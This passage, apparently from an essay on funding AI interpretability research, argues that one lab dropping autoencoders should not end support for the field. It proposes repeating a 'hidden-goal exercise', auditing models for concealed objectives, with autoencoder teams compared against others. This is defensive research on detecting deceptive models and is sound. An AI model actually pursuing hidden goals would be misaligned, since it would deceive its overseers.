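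DeepMind's decision was reasonable for one team with other things to try. If every funder copied it and judged all of interpretability by one method's results, that would be a mistake like the one made after ALPAC. Funders can keep a few groups working for little money, as the small Canadian programme for neural networks did from 2004. Those groups could repeat the hidden-goal exercise with many models, give half the teams autoencoders and the other half everything else, and announce beforehand what difference in success would persuade them to stop.
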